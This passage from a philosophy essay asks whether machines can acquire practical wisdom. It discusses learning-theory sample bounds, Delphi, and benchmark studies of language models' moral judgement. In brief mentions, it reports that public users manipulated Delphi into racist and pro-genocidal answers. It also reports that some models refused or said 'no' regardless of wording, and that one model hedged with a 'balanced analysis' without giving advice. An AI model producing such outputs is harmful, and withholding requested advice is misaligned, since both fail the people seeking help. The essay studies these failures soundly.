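Examples alone never determine how to continue, as the pupil who wrote 1004 after 1000 illustrates. Graff (2024), a different writer from Groff, argues that learners without a shared human form of life may therefore generalise wrongly from moral examples. Wittgenstein used "form of life" to mean the background of common activities and reactions that lets people understand one another's words. Graff's argument is similar to McDowell's view that teaching works because the pupil already finds some situations alike.

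A dataset could contain a thousand records of bus passengers offering their seats to people who need them, all of whom happen to have grey hair. "Offer your seat to people who find standing hard" and "offer your seat to people with grey hair" would both fit every record. A child who has had tired legs will probably learn the first rule, but a machine might learn the second and fail to offer a seat to a pregnant woman with dark hair.

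Guarini's first network made a mistake of this kind when it linked whether a killing was permissible to whether Jack or Jill did it. Matching the training cases for Jack and Jill removes the link, but someone must already know that the killer's sex shouldn't matter. Wallach leaves open whether larger sets of examples would remove such biases.

Sharing a human form of life doesn't prevent these errors. Generations of people learned to respect others but did not extend that respect to foreigners or slaves. Sharing that form of life may not be necessary for learning which cases are alike, either. Guarini gave his later network no information about which cases were alike, but it arranged them by similarity as it learned the verdicts. In that arrangement, a killing to escape an imposed burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network classed it as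 impermissible.

Guarini connects this with an argument by Judith Jarvis Thomson. She compares pregnancy after rape to waking up attached to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Some people who see the similarity still judge abortion and walking away from the violinist differently, and the network might show how that is possible. The result is only suggestive, because it depends on the measure of distance, as Guarini admits, and because closeness inside a network need not match anything people would recognise as moral similarity.

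Graff's argument gives a good reason to test a trained system on cases like the dark-haired pregnant woman, where the human way of continuing differs from others that fit the same records. It doesn't show that the system must fail these tests, and if the system fails one, its trainers can add that case to the examples. There are too many possible wrong continuations to rule out each one this way, but the number of examples a learner needs depends on how many continuations it gives substantial weight to.

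### How many examples are enough

A standard result in machine learning theory concerns a learner that considers a finite set of candidate rules and adopts one that fits all its examples. A rule that would get some fraction of new cases wrong might still fit the examples by luck, but this becomes less likely with each example. A rule that is wrong about one case in ten has a 90 per cent chance of fitting one random example, a 35 per cent chance of fitting ten, and about one chance in 38,000 of fitting a hundred.

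In general, a bad candidate fits *m* independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − *e*)ᵐ, which is no more than exp(−*em*). With *H* candidates, the chance that any bad one survives is at most *H* × exp(−*em*). To keep this below a tolerated chance of failure *d*, it is enough to have

*m* = (1/*e*)(ln *H* + ln(1/*d*))

examples, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the feature in each of the 20 yes-or-no questions about breaking a promise has a weight of −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and the rule is to break the promise if the total exceeds a whole-number threshold. There are 5²⁰ ways to choose the weights and 82 thresholds that make a difference, so *H* is about 8 quadrillion. The table shows how many examples are enough for a learner to be right about at least 90 per cent of new cases (*e* = 0.1), with a 5 per cent chance of failure (*d* = 0.05). In the middle row, every pair of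 features also has a weight between −2 and 2.

| Candidate rules | ln *H* | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums of 20 features | 37 | about 400 |
| Weighted sums that include all 190 pairs | 345 | about 3,500 |
| Every possible pattern | 726,817 | about 7.3 million |

Four hundred examples can pick out a good rule from 8 quadrillion candidates because the number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of *H*, the number of candidates. Squaring *H* only doubles ln *H*. So a learner can consider a vast range of rules, including many with interactions, and still need only as many examples as a busy court might produce.

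In the bottom row, by contrast, the formula gives about seven times as many examples as there are kinds of case. That number is sufficient, but fewer might do. Still, if every pattern is possible, a learner that has seen the verdicts on a million kinds of case has to guess the verdict on the next, because it is "keep" in half of the remaining patterns and "break" in the other half. If all kinds of case are equally common, the learner would need about 1.7 million random examples to be right 90 per cent of the time on average, and by then it would have seen four fifths of the kinds.

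Guarini used 59 examples for his later network, far fewer than the formula would require. The network had 192 weights between its input and its first layer alone. Even if each weight could take only five values, the formula would require more than 3,000 examples. The network still did well on the burden cases, so the formula does not explain its success.

The guarantee holds only if some candidate rule fits the verdicts and new cases come from the same mix as the examples. There may be no such rule if the judge is inconsistent or if features interact in ways the candidates don't allow. Distributional shift violates the second condition.

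Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee covers only average accuracy. If one promise in a thousand involves a threat to someone's life, 400 random examples have about a two-thirds chance of including none. The learner could be wrong about every such promise and still be right about well over 90 per cent of all promises. Someone choosing an adviser might reasonably care more about those cases than about all the others combined.

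### What an argument against datasets would need

Step 6, the claim that no training dataset captures prudence, would follow if prudent verdicts had no learnable pattern. The bottom row of the table shows that learning would then be hopeless. But Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued that it would be just as hopeless for a child. A defender could say that people find a pattern in the cases because they share a sense of similarity that machines lack. But then the pattern is learnable, and Step 6 becomes a claim about what machines start with rather than what a dataset can contain.

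A more promising argument is that nobody can assemble adequate examples. Records leave out what people never thought to write down, such as how a passenger came to notice the woman on the bus. They are most limited for emergencies, which nobody is allowed to stage, and for choices like Gauguin's, on which people still disagree. These are good objections to most datasets proposed for teaching ethics, but they depend on the facts about each dataset, so they can't show in advance that every dataset will fail. Few people have much practice with emergencies either, and those who handle them well must be drawing on something they learned elsewhere.

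Groff and Symons argue partly from novelty, saying that practical circumstances always change and that no fixed set of instances covers them. If a new situation were so unlike earlier ones that nothing anyone had learned applied to it, a prudent person would have no basis for judging it either. If it resembles earlier ones in ways she can detect, a machine might detect the resemblance too. Novelty counts against machines in particular only if people bring something to new situations that they did not get from experience.

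Aristotle thought that people bring something of their own to learning from examples. In a passage that Berberich and Diepold quote, he says that the virtues do not arise in us by nature, but that nature fits us to receive them and habit completes them. A machine may lack whatever in human nature lets people learn so much from a few examples. If it does, and if many more examples can't make up for the lack, this should show in the machine's verdicts on hard cases.

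## How language models handle hard moral cases

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. That text includes novels, court reports, advice columns and arguments about ethics, so it is far broader than Guarini's 59 cases or the imaginary records of deposit disputes. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions, and many people now ask such models for personal advice.

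Tests of language models help show whether a machine can match a prudent person's verdicts and give good reasons for them, but they reveal little about whether it can be prudent.

### Delphi

The first large experiment of this kind was Delphi, a language model trained specifically on moral judgements. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgements about everyday acts. The judgements came from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Many entries are variations on one another, because the researchers also turned statements into questions and into their opposites. On cases held back from training, Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers 92.8 per cent of the time.

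The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), compares Delphi with general-purpose models from OpenAI. GPT-3 agreed with the crowdworkers 60.2 per cent of the time and GPT-4 79.5 per cent. The test measured how well each model predicted one particular crowd's answers, and only Delphi had trained on answers from that crowd, so GPT-4's lower score doesn't show that it had worse moral judgement.

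Delphi was right 86.9 per cent of the time after training on only a thousandth of the data, or roughly 1,700 judgements. It needed so few because the underlying network had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary text and on questions about common sense. This earlier training prepared Delphi much as Aristotle thought human nature prepares people, which suggests that a machine can get at least some of its preparation from other data.

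Delphi was also sensitive to context. It rated ignoring a friend's phone call as rude outside working hours but okay during them, and ignoring a call from one's boss as wrong during working hours but okay outside them. Ignoring a call from one's parents was rude, but okay if they had abandoned their child. The effect of the time of day depended on who was calling, which is the kind of variation that particularists emphasise, and Delphi made these distinctions without anyone having written a rule for them. If the argument about prudence predicts that machines will apply a generalisation rigidly when the details change, Delphi is good evidence against it.

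Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi on 259 new situations, made by adding context to simple acts. The added context always shifted Delphi's verdicts in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5 per cent of cases by a similar amount.

Delphi's failures were as striking as its successes. The researchers put it on a public website, where visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that a disclaimer appeared within days. Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, and spending $15,000 or $15 million as okay. It gave a negative answer only at $15 billion. It also handled exceptions to the law poorly. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of running a red light, which an emergency might excuse but being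 in a hurry never does.

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3 per cent of the 8,094 sentences, most often those about poor or homeless people. The figure fell to 0.2 per cent when the researchers changed "have" to "should have", so Delphi may have treated some of the original sentences as descriptions of how the world is. Other errors clearly came from training on the judgements of crowdworkers, most of whom were educated white Americans. For example, Delphi labelled it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive.

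Matching the crowd's judgments perfectly would not have made Delphi's verdicts prudent. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares Delphi to a system that predicts how people answer mathematics questions. If many people believe that division always makes numbers smaller, the system will give that answer too, and it will score well without being good at mathematics.

### Advice that people rate highly

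*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard by comparing GPT-4o with an expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist", an advice column in *The New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

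In a similar experiment at the Wharton business school, described in Knowledge at Wharton, people preferred ChatGPT's advice to Appiah's 59.6 per cent of the time. Ethics professors and clergy also took part, and could not tell which advice was more useful. Their judgment matters more than the public's because they should be better at spotting a bad argument.

These results are impressive for anyone who expected machines to give crude moral advice. But the raters never found out what happened to anyone who took the advice, so, like Kahneman with his officer candidates, they could feel confident without being right. Appiah's columns are also online, so GPT-4o may have been trained on some of the replies its advice was compared with.

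Readers may also confuse good writing with good judgement. In a study by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing their source, and they rated GPT-4's higher than those written by undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to GPT-4's style. Style matters somewhat, because good advisers need tact, but it should not make bad advice look correct.

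Another way to test a model is to ask it to rate how right or wrong various acts are. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports on a comparison of ratings of 60 situations by 940 people and two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o. The models' ratings correlated highly with the people's average ratings, but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. Both findings can be true because correlation is not affected by differences of scale. If people rate three acts at −2, 0 and 2 and a model rates them at −4, 0 and 4, the correlation is perfect although two of the three ratings differ. The OpenAI models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

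*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* found a similar pattern in choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. On an index of how strongly a feature affects the choice, people scored 0.4 for sparing the law-abiding and most GPT-4o models scored about 0.8. For sparing humans over pets, the scores were 0.6 and 0.9. In both cases the models favoured the same side as people but gave it more weight. This difference could easily change a verdict when two considerations conflict, although a prudent person's weights might also differ from the average person's.

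### Answers that depend on the wording

PsyPost reports that in 2025 Vanessa Cheung and colleagues tested language models on moral dilemmas and found that the models, unlike people, tended to answer "no" however the question was put. If the daughter of the 84-year-old driver asked such a model whether she should tell him to stop driving, it might say no, and it might also say no if she asked whether she should leave the matter alone. The models also had a stronger bias than people towards doing nothing. The pattern appeared across different models, kinds of dilemma and ways of asking.

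Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that merely labeling two options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" could change a model's choice. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not hold, because the researchers may have measured a preference for a label.

The models in these studies sometimes changed their advice when someone relabelled the options. A prudent person would not do this, so the models did not reliably match a prudent person's verdicts. This supports the traditional argument's prediction that machines will fail, but not its explanation that they fail because practical matters vary so much, since these models failed when nothing relevant had changed. The fault is also easier to detect than poor judgement about a new situation, because an engineer can ask each question with the options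 labelled each way and look for contradictions without knowing the right answer.

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian between versions. GPT-4o's success against Appiah and the biases that Cheung and colleagues found may therefore not hold for newer models.

### Scoring the reasons

A model could reach good verdicts for bad reasons, and a hard case may have more than one defensible verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) therefore scores the model's reasoning. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, some about advising people and others about decisions that an AI system has to make for itself. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these cases. A criterion might require the model to mention a particular person's interests, or to avoid recommending something illegal.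 Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful) to 3 (critically important).

The researchers tested 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas. The models included three sizes of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, three versions of Gemini 2.5, and models from DeepSeek and Qwen. The researchers mainly scored the "thinking trace", the text a model generates before its final answer. The table gives the percentage of criteria that the traces satisfied.

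| What the criteria cover | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying what matters | 52.7 | 32.1 | 69.1 |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6 | 32.1 | 71.0 |
| Weighing considerations against one another | 47.9 | 26.9 | 65.1 |
| Helping to resolve the dilemma | 50.1 | 27.0 | 71.1 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1 | 72.0 | 85.5 |

The low score for weighing considerations seems to support Groff and Symons, who expected trained systems to struggle when values conflict. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer did not mention that pupils who relied too much on the tutor might think less for themselves and so do worse in the next tournament, though GPT-5-mini's did. Claude Opus 4.1 had a different weakness. It promised a balanced analysis instead of suggesting what to do, which would exasperate someone who had asked a prudent friend for help.

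It is hard to tell how bad these scores are, though, because no group of people took the whole test. Philosophers wrote answers of around 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas. Their best answers averaged 0.53 out of 1, and the best answers for the opposite conclusions averaged 0.55. The small difference suggests that the criteria do not favour one side, while the low averages show that an able person may satisfy far fewer than all of them. If Aquinas is right that only a few circumstances change the judgement, one would not want a prudent adviser to list every consideration anyway.

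The thinking traces are not strictly comparable either. Developers of open models publish the full trace, but for closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini the researchers usually had only a summary. Gemini's low scores may therefore partly reflect what the summaries left out. A longer trace is also more likely to satisfy a criterion, which may be why the smallest model in some families scored highest.

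The researchers found almost no correlation between these scores and the models' results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. If this result held up, it would fit Aristotle's remark about young people and geometry. But the test covered only 14 models, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

In a smaller set of 150 cases, the models had to reason according to a particular moral theory. They averaged 65.9 per cent when following Kant and 64.8 per cent when following the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, but 58.0 per cent when following Aristotle. A follower of Aristotle might have expected roughly this result, since Kant and Bentham each offer a principle to apply. But scores varied much more between models than between theories. On Aristotelian reasoning, Qwen's largest model scored 74.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 per cent.

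### Noticing what matters

Whoever writes a moral dilemma down has already done part of a prudent person's work. The passenger on the bus had to notice the elderly woman, but a model that reads "an elderly woman has nowhere to sit" only has to respond. Kilov and colleagues call such descriptions "pre-highlighted". The writer has left out most of the irrelevant detail, used words such as "steal" or "lie" that indicate what is at stake, and usually ended with a question that makes the need for a decision obvious.

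Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to see how much this helps, using the same six models in both: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, models and ordinary people responded to 12 dilemmas from published research. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why each mattered, reached a conclusion and identified what other information would help. Another 590 people then compared the responses in pairs. The second experiment used 12 new stories with irrelevant details and little morally loaded language, and added responses from professional philosophers.

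They estimated a score *b* for each model, with people's responses fixed at 0, so that the chance of a rater preferring the model's response to the human one is 1/(1 + exp(−*b*)). GPT-4o scored 0.33 on identifying the relevant features of published dilemmas, so raters would prefer its response about 58 per cent of the time. Three other models also did significantly better than people on this task, and none did worse. On the new stories, three models did worse than people and none did significantly better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which lowers the chance of a rater preferring its response from about 53 per cent to 41 per cent.

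One explanation is that the models have more trouble separating relevant details from irrelevant ones. Another is that the published dilemmas, and discussions of them, were in the models' training data. The second experiment removed both advantages at once, so it can't show which mattered more. Either way, the result is a good reason to distrust high scores on familiar dilemmas. The change was modest, though, and GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 still did about as well as people. GPT-4o may have had some help, because the researchers had used it to rewrite the stories.

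The philosophers did no better than ordinary people on any of the five tasks. Perhaps, as Aristotle might have expected, training in philosophy doesn't make people better at everyday moral problems. Or perhaps the raters could not recognise a better answer, in which case their preferences are weaker evidence of the quality of a model's answers than they seem. The same doubt applies to the people who preferred GPT-4o's answers to Appiah's.

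Some of the same researchers tested newer models without raters. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a model that can tell what matters in a case should list the same features with or without irrelevant material. They created 1,000 short cases and then added distractions, such as an emotional story, morally irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20.

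To compare two lists of features, the researchers used a separate network that turns each phrase into a list of 4,096 numbers, with similar numbers for phrases of similar meaning. They measured the similarity of two phrases by the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. They then matched each feature in one response with the most similar feature in the other and averaged the similarities. The models' responses with and without distractions had average similarities of 0.80 to 0.86, whereas responses to unrelated cases averaged about 0.61. A much smaller and weaker model often scored no higher than unrelated cases did, so the measure can detect failure.

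The distractions often changed how many features the models listed. Kilov and colleagues think this mostly reflects how finely a model divides up the same content, but they accept that their measure may be too coarse to tell, which is a serious worry. Suppose a model lists ten features of a case and, when distracted, finds nine of them again, each with a similarity of 0.86. It misses the tenth, whose closest match scores only 0.6. The average falls from 0.86 to 0.83, still far above the score for unrelated cases. But if the case is about returning a sword and the missing feature is that its owner has joined the enemy, the model has missed the fact that should decide the case.

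Stable answers may also be consistently wrong. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that the models do well without distractions, but those comparisons tested earlier models. The distractions make the task more realistic, but the cases are still presented entirely in words. The researchers say that their results do not show how a model would do in practice.

It is still unclear whether machines will miss what a prudent person notices. The experiment with new stories gave some support to the claim that they will, for three models released by early 2025, but the 2026 test found no sign of widespread failure in eight later models. Neither experiment tested whether a model would notice a moral question that came up while it was doing something else.

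### Combining written principles with trained judgement

Delphi's creators responded to its failures by adding principles. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 looking for patterns in people's moral judgements. He later argued that general principles should also correct those judgements, because many people may share a prejudice.

Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The first was to choose better training examples. They took 78,131 questions that the public had asked Delphi, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and had people correct the answers. Training on these corrections reduced Delphi's error rate on human rights from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. The principle that people have equal rights guided the choice of examples, but Delphi still learned only from them.

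Their second method applied rules at the moment of answering. Asked about "mass genocide for greater good", the hybrid program splits the description into parts and gets Delphi's verdict on each. Delphi rates genocide as bad and achieving a greater good as good. The program adds verdicts from ten written moral principles, including "do not kill", then looks for the answer that fits the most verdicts, which here is that the act is wrong. The hybrid was 3.7 per cent more accurate than Delphi on such extreme questions, but 2 per cent less accurate on ordinary cases from the Norm Bank. One would expect this if a few prohibitions hold almost without exception while most everyday decisions depend on the details.

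The companies that make today's leading models also use written principles. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because rules cannot anticipate every situation. It makes a few exceptions, as Aristotle did for murder, because strict rules are more predictable and harder for a manipulative user to argue away. For example, Claude must never help someone make weapons capable of killing large numbers of people.

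OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by who issued them. OpenAI's firm rules come before the instructions of a developer who builds a product on the model, and a developer's instructions come before a user's. Other provisions are defaults that developers or users can change. This ranking settles some conflicts that the default rules about the novelist left open. But if she has asked for both honesty and encouragement, the model still needs judgement to decide how frank to be about her book.

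Developers can use written principles in training in several ways. In a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle, and rewrites it. Suppose the principle is to be honest without needless cruelty, and the draft calls someone's novel hopeless. The model might point out that this is cruel and unhelpful, and write a reply that explains what is wrong with the ending. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Then a model compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that better fits the principles, and these choices supply the reward for further training. OpenAI has also trained models to recall the relevant parts of its written policies and reason about them before answering.

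The network applies a word like "cruel" using what it learned from a vast number of examples of how people use it. No line of code states when a reply is cruel, so the network differs from a program of rules like the one for returning swords. Its training data are also more than a record of verdicts, because someone's stated principles determined which answers it learned to prefer. Applying those principles takes judgement, which the trained network supplies, well or badly.

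This matters for the argument because steps 5 and 6 consider rules and data separately. Even if neither could capture prudence alone, a combination might, since each might supply what the other lacks. A defender of the argument would need to name something that both lack. Motives and feelings are the obvious candidates, but no test of written answers can settle whether a model has them. If the missing thing is an ability that affects verdicts, such as noticing what nobody has pointed out, its absence should show up in what a model does. A constitution only records how a company wants its model to behave, so checking for that ability would require watching the model work in situations that nobody had prepared as a moral test.
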